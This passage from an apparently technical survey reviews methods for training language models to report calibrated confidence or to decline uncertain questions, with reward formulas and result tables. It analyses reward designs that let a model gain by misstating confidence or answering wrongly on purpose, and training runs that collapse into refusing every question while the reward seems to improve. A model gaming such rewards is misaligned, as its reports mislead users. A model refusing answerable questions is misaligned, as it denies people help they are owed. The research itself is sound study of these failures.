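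| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.055 | 0.032 |

RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. "Overconfidence-4" penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence, and the hybrid does the reverse. Correctness-only training is at the overconfident end of the range because it never penalizes an inaccurate confidence figure.

A reward's lean matters because models don't always state the true probability, and the lean affects whether they overstate or understate it. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight rewards from across the range. The models generally became less overconfident as the rewards moved towards the underconfident end. The one exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to follow the required answer format.

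A developer could use this to suit a product, for example by choosing a more cautious reward where false confidence does more harm than needless doubt. But under the most cautious reward, the hybrid, Qwen2.5-3B reached only 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% under correctness-only training, even though the hybrid meets all the conditions. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives the model less reward for attempting difficult problems. A model that honestly reports 30% confidence receives 0.05 on average under the hybrid, compared with 0.09 under RLCR.

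### RLCR on the subjects it was trained on

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that produced overconfident forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

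On test questions that included all the necessary paragraphs, a model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37 and nearly always stated a confidence above 90%. A model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and used the whole range of confidence. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the first model. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% when training only for correctness.

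Discrimination improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.47 to 0.67 on mathematics. On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better, at 0.72, but they were far too high as confidence figures. On mathematics, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict whether answers were right reached 0.78. RLCR matched that when the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of how to analyse its own solutions.

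Calibration also improved more for some models than for others. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B, which is still a large error for a model tested on the kind of question it was trained on.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was still only 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

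In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the model reasons first, and training then scores the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The paper compares the Brier score with a linear score that gives an equally detailed training signal but favours putting all the probability on one answer. The Brier version ranked answers by reliability better in three of four comparisons, and accuracy didn't differ in any of them. This suggests that the gain came from the proper scoring rule.

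Damani and colleagues included in every RLCR prompt, in both training and testing, an instruction to state a confidence. Their results show that a model can learn to give a good figure when asked, but not whether it would give one unasked. A developer could put the instruction in the hidden system prompt that precedes every conversation, so that users would see a confidence figure without asking for it.

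### Scoring only the confidence

A reward can encourage deliberate errors only if it affects the choice of answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by training confidence separately. The model first gives an answer, which is then fixed. In a second step it states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training adjusts only this step. The model therefore can't improve its log score by choosing a worse answer. The researchers keep the stated probability slightly away from 0 and 1, where the penalty could become infinite.

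Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, reduced its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe trained on the model's internal activity had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82). The model's stated confidence was therefore at least as informative about its reliability as the probe's estimate.

The method calibrated other models less well. Gemma-2-9B finished with an ECE of 0.092 and Qwen2.5-3B with 0.148, though both had AUROCs above 0.86. On questions with several right answers, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, but its AUROC reached only 0.69.

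Training only the confidence figure does not improve the answers, so a developer who wants better reasoning has to train for that separately. The order may matter. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was fairly good at 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suspect that correctness training had left too little variety in the model's outputs for it to learn from, and that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

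### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues' proof implies that the best possible model under RLCR is as accurate as the best possible one under a binary reward. But in their experiments they measured accuracy losses of 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, and other groups that reran the method have found larger losses.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with the binary reward, RLCR and their own variant. In RL-ARC, the model gives a second confidence figure, for whether its reasoning is sound. The reward is RLCR's minus a further penalty, which grows with the gap between the two confidences when the answer is right and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

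With these extra terms, RL-ARC no longer makes an honest figure the best choice. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets its highest expected reward by stating 40%. A model still can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because the highest expected reward available rises with the chance of being right. RL-ARC therefore favours caution, which may be part of why it reduces overconfidence.

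Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the loss of accuracy has a mathematical cause. An overconfident model can reduce its calibration error by producing fewer high-confidence responses, but if those responses are also the most likely to be right, its accuracy falls too. The researchers prove that, under these conditions, the change that most improves calibration works against the change that most improves accuracy.

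This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best model that training could reach rather than the individual steps along the way. Every training run stops before reaching that model, so it may still show the effects of the conflict.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, trains both skills at once with separate rewards. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence figure only for closeness to a target. The target is a weighted average of that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the fraction of all answers sampled for the same question that are right. For example, if three of eight answers are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.69 for the right answers and 0.19 for the wrong ones.

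The target gives the model a steadier signal than a right-or-wrong label. But the reward uses the absolute distance from the target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would maximize its reward by stating 0.19 for all eight, even though its accuracy is 0.375. So the method calibrates well in experiments, but the reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

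The table gives accuracy on the training subject, with ECE in brackets:

| Subject and model | Correctness only | RLCR | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% (0.37) | 62.1% (0.03) | |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | 72.9% (0.26) | 72.7% (0.10) | |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% (0.40) | 54.8% (0.22) | RL-ARC: 56.5% (0.18) |
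| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | 66.6% (0.32) | 66.0% (0.16) | RL-ARC: 66.1% (0.15) |
| Mathematics, Llama-8B (Lee and Lee) | 59.5% (0.35) | 52.1% (0.29) | RL-ARC: 56.7% (0.25) |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Ma and colleagues) | 57.4% (0.37) | 56.5% (0.14) | DCPO: 60.8% (0.13) |

RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training in every row, usually by 2 points or less, but by more than 7 for the Llama model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the size of the gap depends on which baseline is used. The correctness-trained model scored 57.4% when it had to state a confidence, and 60.4% when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities instead. RLCR scored nearly 4 points below the second figure, and some of that gap may come from having to produce a confidence figure.

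In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR scored lower mainly on the hardest problems. Compared with the correctness-trained model that also stated its confidence, it did better on MATH-500 and on two problem sets from the AMC, an American school competition. It did worse on the AIME, the next and much harder round, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 papers. That gap is about two problems, since a year's AIME papers contain only 30. In programming, RLCR lost 5.3 points on one version of the difficult LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on the easier HumanEval+. Test difficulty may also explain why Lee and Lee found a bigger loss than Damani and colleagues did with the same model and source of training problems, since Lee and Lee's average included AIME and AMC problems.

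The RLCR formula suggests one reason for this. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%, while under a binary reward it is always 1. A model that learns to state honest, low confidence on hard problems therefore gains less reward for solving them. This explanation is a conjecture, and Tan and colleagues' results don't clearly support it, since RLCR lowered their model's DeepMath score by between 1 and 2 points at every level of difficulty.

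There is better evidence that separating the rewards helps. When Ma and colleagues recombined them but kept the rest of their method, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.26. Training for calibration therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the simplest method often does. All these experiments used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect on a frontier model's accuracy is unknown.

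### Several answers, each with a probability

If a model gives only one answer, with 40% confidence, the user doesn't know which other answers make up the remaining 60%. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with a probability. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model suggested tuberculosis (0.40), pneumonia (0.30) and bronchitis (0.30).

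The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. Averaging makes deliberate errors even less attractive than under RLCR, because a right answer adds at least two-thirds of a point whatever its stated confidence.

On a set of medical cases that often have several acceptable diagnoses, this model found more of them than an ordinary RLCR model that answered three separate times, and used less than half as much text. Its first answer was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give a single answer. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out might accept the lower accuracy, but someone who reads only the first answer would be worse off.

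The method worked less well on HotpotQA questions that lacked necessary paragraphs. Fewer than 30% of the model's sets of three answers contained the right one, so the three probabilities should usually have added up to much less than 1. Even after training, the model tended to make them add up to 1, which left too little probability for the case where all three answers were wrong. The ECE for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model.

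## Can a model be trained to decline when it is unsure?

When a model reports its confidence, the user has to decide whether to rely on the answer. Developers can instead train the model to withhold answers that are too likely to be wrong. They usually use a three-way reward that gives 1 point for a right answer, gives 0 for an abstention and deducts λ points for a wrong answer.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

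$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject a doubtful input.

Unlike the binary reward, this one lets GRPO learn from groups of replies that contain no right answer. If a group of eight has six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward with λ = 1 is −0.75, so each abstention scores 0.75 above average and becomes more likely.

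### What a fixed penalty achieves

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a penalty of 1 to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They report results with and without giving the models retrieved documents.

| Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| With documents, correctness only | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
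| With documents, three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Without documents, before training | 40.1% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Without documents, correctness only | 42.8% | 0% | 57.2% |
| Without documents, three-way reward | 38.7% | 45.0% | 16.3% |

Compared with correctness-only training, the three-way reward lowered the error rate by 20 percentage points with documents and by 41 points without them. The share of right answers fell by about 4 points with documents and by a similar amount without them. The drop was larger for Qwen2.5-7B. Without documents, it declined 66% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell from 35% to 25%.

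Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for an abstention, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% reduced right answers by 6.1 points and errors by 3.6 points, so about 63% of the extra answers withheld would have been right. That fits the rule, under which those extra answers should each have a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

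| λ | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 reduced errors by 5 percentage points and right answers by less than 1, although more than a quarter of the drop in errors came from fewer malformed replies, which counted as wrong. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced right answers by 19 percentage points and errors by only 2.5. The increase was still worthwhile if an error really is as bad as losing 10 points, because under that scoring the model trained with the higher penalty averages 0.35 points per problem, compared with 0.30 for the other. These results may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the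 researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

They also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got the remaining 3% wrong. It declined far more of the hard puzzles than of the easy ones.

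When a model abstains, the question can also be passed to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the λ = 10 model first and moved to the next, less cautious model after each abstention. This chain solved 90% of the problems with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the unpenalised model solved 91%.

The prompts for all of these models offered "I don't know" as an option. Offering this option has little effect by itself, since well-known models without this training rarely abstained on school mathematics even when the prompt included a penalty of 100 points. But the experiments don't show whether the trained models would decline if the prompt didn't mention the option.

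### How training can end in total refusal

With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model ended up declining every puzzle. The best policy would still have answered those that the model solved more than 95% of the time. With a penalty of 10, the share of easy puzzles the model declined rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a reward that favours selective answering can produce a model that refuses everything. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and a model is right 95% of the time on the easy half of its questions and 25% of the time on the hard half. Answering an easy question earns 0.73 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.13. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which earns about 0.36 points per question overall,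 whereas answering everything loses 1.2.

The model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it on one question also changes how readily it answers others. The losses from answering hard questions outweigh the gains from answering easy ones, so the model becomes less likely to answer either kind. It could recover by learning to tell them apart, but it learns when answering is worthwhile only from the answers it gives, and it gives fewer and fewer as training continues.

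Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.2 towards 0, because every abstention scores 0. A developer watching the reward curve would see steady improvement while the model answered fewer and fewer questions. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty, which might be expected to stop the drift. The reason it fails is visible in the formula for how strongly training pushes the model towards answering a given question:

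$$P(1-P)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

Here P is the probability that the model answers, m is the average reward for answering, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. v is the model's current log-odds of answering, ln(P/(1−P)), and v₀ is the original value. The factor P(1−P) multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty, and it approaches 0 as the model stops answering.

Suppose the original model answered 88% of the time. When P has fallen to 12%, the KL penalty pulls it back with a strength of 0.42 (before weighting by β). When P has fallen to 1 in 22,000, the pull is only 0.0005, even though the log-odds are three times as far from their original value as they were at 12%.

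The KL penalty is also too small to discourage refusal. If this model refuses everything, the penalty is β times ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. At typical β values of 0.05 or less, that is at most about 0.1 points, while refusing saves 1.2 points per question. A KL penalty calculated in the opposite direction, by averaging over the original model's replies, would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but standard training doesn't use that version.

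In this analysis, the collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share parameters, and the model chooses during training whether to abstain. The proofs cover simplified models, so they can't establish how an ordinary language model will behave.

### How GRPO turns a threshold of 82% into 50%

GRPO can also change the threshold for answering, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division made forecasts miscalibrated in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. When a model rarely answers, a group of eight replies usually contains at most one answer.

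- If the answer is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the answer scores +2.65.
- If the answer is wrong and λ is 4.5, the rewards are one −4.5 and seven 0s. The standard deviation is 4.5 times as large, so the answer scores −2.65.

The penalty now counts only as much as the reward, as if λ were 1. Training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even between 50% and 82%, where the reward was meant to discourage answering. If the model starts answering these questions more often, groups contain several answers and the larger penalty takes effect again. Che and colleagues calculate that the two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so how often the model declines these questions depends on the group size, not on the penalty the developer chose.

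### The collapse in trained models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The first token of each reply committed the model to answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. They trained with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to rule out that division as the cause of any collapse.

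The researchers then tested the model on 500 new questions that it could answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, though it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control experiment that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

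A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, even though this model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. Its probability of answering stayed near 1 in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. Few developers would have waited that long, given that the runs on logic puzzles lasted 312 steps.

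Che and colleagues designed their mixture to cause a collapse and did not test refusals written in ordinary prose. But in *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in a more ordinary setting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a penalty of 1 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. With small training batches of 64, the model soon declined every question. All its replies then earned 0, which left GRPO with no training signal.

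Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided this with the same penalty because its questions were easy enough for answering everything to earn points. The results with documents fit this explanation, since Llama got 53% of its answers right before training, just above the 50% threshold, compared with 41% on NaturalQuestions. TruthRL's penalty was also only 1, so there was no larger penalty for GRPO's division to cancel out.

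### Rewards that adjust to what the model knows

KARL tries to prevent the collapse by rewarding abstention only on questions the model currently can't answer. If at least one reply in a group is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions lose 1. If no reply is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1.

In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the binary reward, so the model can improve its answers before the pressure to abstain increases. In the second stage, all of them use the KARL reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

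| NaturalQuestions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, penalty of 1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL kept more right answers than the fixed penalty but also allowed more wrong ones. For Llama, 60% of the additional answers were right, so KARL is the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. For Qwen, only 43% were right, so KARL does worse even if the harm and benefit are equal.

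The reward encourages some of this guessing. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, 83% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one right answer. In those groups, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so KARL can train the model to answer even when its chance of being right is well below 50%.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a gentler adjustment. It keeps the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and scores the group with GRPO as usual, then adds 1 − 2s to the score of each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers that were right. Each abstention therefore gains 0.5 if one attempt in four was right and loses 0.5 if three in four were.

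Changing the abstention reward before GRPO scores the group would be simpler, but it would change the group's average reward. On hard questions, the average would rise and weaken the signal from the few right answers. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points and abstention barely improved.

The evidence that TIAR helps is weak. A model trained with it chose when to abstain better than one trained with the fixed reward on only 17 of the 31 sets of questions in AbstentionBench, and the comparison rests on a single training run. TIAR's adjustment changes sign at 50%, so it reinforces the existing threshold without moving it. When every attempt at a question fails, TIAR rewards abstention even more strongly, so it doesn't remove the incentive that led to the collapse.

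Wei and colleagues had already tried a fixed version of the same idea. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. Rewarding abstention on the marked questions lowered the model's score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suspect the marks went out of date as the model changed during training. KARL and TIAR avoid that problem by judging each question from the model's latest replies.

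### Learning a confidence figure and applying the threshold later

A fixed penalty gives a model one level of caution, but a student checking homework may want a different level from a doctor checking a dose. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one model that could serve both. For each training question, they chose a random threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt along with the scoring rule, and set the penalty to t/(1 − t).

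The attempt failed, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct declined about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where a guess can't lose points. The researchers attributed the failure to the difficulty of learning from so many different penalties at once.

They then trained the model to answer every question and state its confidence. If the stated confidence is below the threshold t, the system then replaces the answer with an abstention. To train the confidence, they rescaled the three-way reward to keep it between −1 and 1 and averaged it over all thresholds. This average is the RLCR reward, which fits Tan and colleagues' proof that safe confidence rewards are averages over different penalties for errors.

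Wu and colleagues trained the models on mathematics and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The table reports a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped.

| BeyondAIME | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained confidence figure | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
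| Qwen3-4B, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

With a confidence threshold of 50%, the model trained to give a confidence figure kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one in 78% of cases, compared with 39% for the model trained only on correctness. On the easier AIME problems from 2024, training the confidence figure reduced the smoothed ECE from 0.22 to 0.03, and accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 70.5% for correctness-only training.

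The critic in the table is a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. Its prediction at the end of a reply can serve as a confidence estimate with little extra computation during training. This estimate was the best calibrated of the four, but users would see it only if the developer kept the critic running and displayed its output.

The same approach can mark doubtful steps within a solution. The model gives each step a confidence, and training scores only the lowest one against the final result. This raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79. Multiplying the confidences worked less well, perhaps because it can hide overconfidence. For example, if the model states 80% confidence in every step of a wrong ten-step solution, the product is about 11%, which looks reasonable for a wrong answer.

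Che and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for the collapse into refusal, which is to make the model answer every question in training so that it keeps producing the answers it needs to learn from. Their reward counts correctness twice as heavily as the Brier score, which leaves a wider margin than RLCR does before deliberate errors become worthwhile. At 1.5 billion parameters, this approach raised coverage from 47% to about 80% on the mixture that had caused the collapse. At 7 billion, coverage reached 98%. They read the model's confidence from its internal activity rather than from its written reply.

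### Making the stated threshold work

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a model could learn to follow a threshold in its prompt. The paper attributed the earlier failure to the reward and the training method.

One cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, the division produces the same scores whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9, so the model can't learn from that group that the threshold matters. The other cause was the penalty t/(1 − t), which reaches 99 points at a threshold of 99%. Without the division, a few questions with penalties that large can dominate an update and make training unstable.

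Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division and caps the training thresholds at 90%. It also multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b. This shrinks rewards at high thresholds, but it scales the rewards for right and wrong answers equally, so it doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training. The large early penalties teach the model to distinguish thresholds, and the smaller later ones keep training stable. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

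He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA. Across eight test sets, raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, 9 points short of the 90% threshold. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 10 for an RLCR model whose answers the researchers filtered by stated confidence.

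RLCR and RLEC each led at one model size on a score that rewards right answers and penalises errors across all the thresholds. RLCR scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). When the larger models answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar, so RLEC seems to follow the requested threshold more closely without being much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLEC also allows finer control, because the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10%.

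There is good evidence that the division matters. He and colleagues repeated the earlier method on their own model and data, and it failed in the same way. When they put the division back into RLEC, the model again behaved almost the same at every threshold.

The division can't be the whole explanation, though. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model with the penalty stated in the prompt, using a method that left out the division. Its rate of declining rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty went from 0 to 10, compared with 34 for models trained separately at each penalty. Their rewards weren't scaled to limit the larger penalties, which may have weakened the effect. The MATH problems also left less room for caution to vary, since the unpenalised model already solved 88% of them.

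RLEC still lets the model abstain during training, so in principle the model could learn to always abstain. This did not happen in any of the reported runs, possibly because answers were still rewarded at the low thresholds in the training mixture.

A user who types only a question doesn't supply a threshold. The developer would have to put one in the system prompt with RLEC, or choose a cut-off with a confidence figure. Training with a fixed penalty builds the threshold into the model, so no one has to state it, but changing it requires retraining the model.

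## What training data teach a model to put doubt into words?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces sometimes, so Gao and colleagues' model never recovered once it had stopped abstaining. Developers can avoid this by first tuning the model on examples that express doubt where it is warranted. A human writer can't decide by intuition which answers should express doubt, because the right amount depends on what that particular model has learned.

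### Sixteen answers to one question

Suppose a developer asks a model 16 times who wrote a little-known novel. Eight replies name Adams, five name Baker and three name Clark. The author was Baker, so the model's success rate is 5/16, or 31%. The developer can turn that rate into a training example in several ways:

- a number, as in "Baker. Confidence: 31%"
- a hedge, as in "It may have been Baker, but I'm not sure"
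- an abstention, "I don't know", if the developer wants the model to decline below 50%.

If 15 of the 16 replies had been right, the target would simply be "Baker".

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. The standard error here is about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 40%. A model with a 17% chance of answering correctly would still get all 16 wrong about one time in 20, and the developer would then label the question as unknown.

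A developer without an answer key can use agreement between the replies instead. Half of them name Adams, so the label for that answer would be 50%, even though the answer is wrong. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which is often a good guide to accuracy but fails when the model has learned a falsehood.

### The first doubt-labelled data

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built such data for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They divided arithmetic into many narrow question types, measured the model's success rate on 100 questions of each type, and used that rate as the target confidence for every question of that type. The target was either a percentage or one of five levels from "lowest" to "highest", and the two worked about equally well.

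The researchers trained the model on addition and subtraction, where its typical accuracy was 21%. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where its typical accuracy was 65%. Its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant confidence level fitted to the training questions. It was still underconfident after training on harder questions. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant.

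Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to factual questions in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model each training question once, then trained it on the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In 10 of 12 comparisons with ordinary tuning on the same answers, this made the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

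A second version needs no answer key to choose which questions to label as unsure. The researchers asked the model each question ten times and attached "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied replies. This version did better than the first in 8 of 12 comparisons, but always labeling half the questions is arbitrary. If a model knew 90% of the answers, at least four in five of the "unsure" labels would be on questions it could answer.

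### Why the data must fit the model

A model learns to doubt its own knowledge if its training examples hedge on things it knows, and it learns to make up plausible names if they give confident answers to things it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues' labels could cause the first error, since "10 × 10 = 100" could be labeled with low confidence just because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3.

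Zhang and colleagues blame the second error for much hallucination, arguing that tuning a model only on correct answers teaches it to guess. Their own results give this partial support. The table shows how often three models declined questions that have no answer:

| Unanswerable questions declined | Before tuning | Tuned on correct answers | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 19% | 5% | 91% |
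| LLaMA-7B | 17% | 35% | 95% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28% | 12% | 97% |

Tuning on correct answers made two of the models decline less often, but LLaMA-7B declined twice as often as before. The same split appeared on two other sets of unanswerable questions. R-Tuning's high scores also call for caution, since a model that expressed doubt about every question would score 100%. The researchers also prompted the doubt by asking the model after each answer whether it was sure.

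A model trained to copy human doubt would hedge in the wrong places. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. Examples taken from a different language model carry the same risk, because that model will have different weaknesses.

The right label can also change for a single model. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that read retrieved documents, and makes refusal the target when the model and its documents together don't supply the answer. Training also changes what a model can answer, so labels made beforehand go out of date. Wei and colleagues suspected this of their list of unknown questions.

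R-Tuning only partly avoids the problem it describes. Its "unsure" examples still contain the correct answer, so the model trains on facts it has just got wrong, even though they are marked as unsure.

### Labels from one attempt, or from the spread of many

Repeated sampling is expensive, and *ConfTuner* shows that it isn't always necessary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had a model answer each question once and state a confidence from 0% to 100%. They then read off the probability $q_i$ that the model gave to each possible figure $i$, and trained it to reduce

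$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the average Brier score over all the figures the model might have stated, so training favours the figure nearest the true success rate. One attempt per question is enough because the model learns from many similar questions, and their lucky and unlucky outcomes average out.

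To train models with ConfTuner, Li and colleagues used 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. An earlier method, SaySelf, used 90,000 questions with 100 samples each. Averaged over five test sets, ConfTuner reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and the model remained very overconfident.

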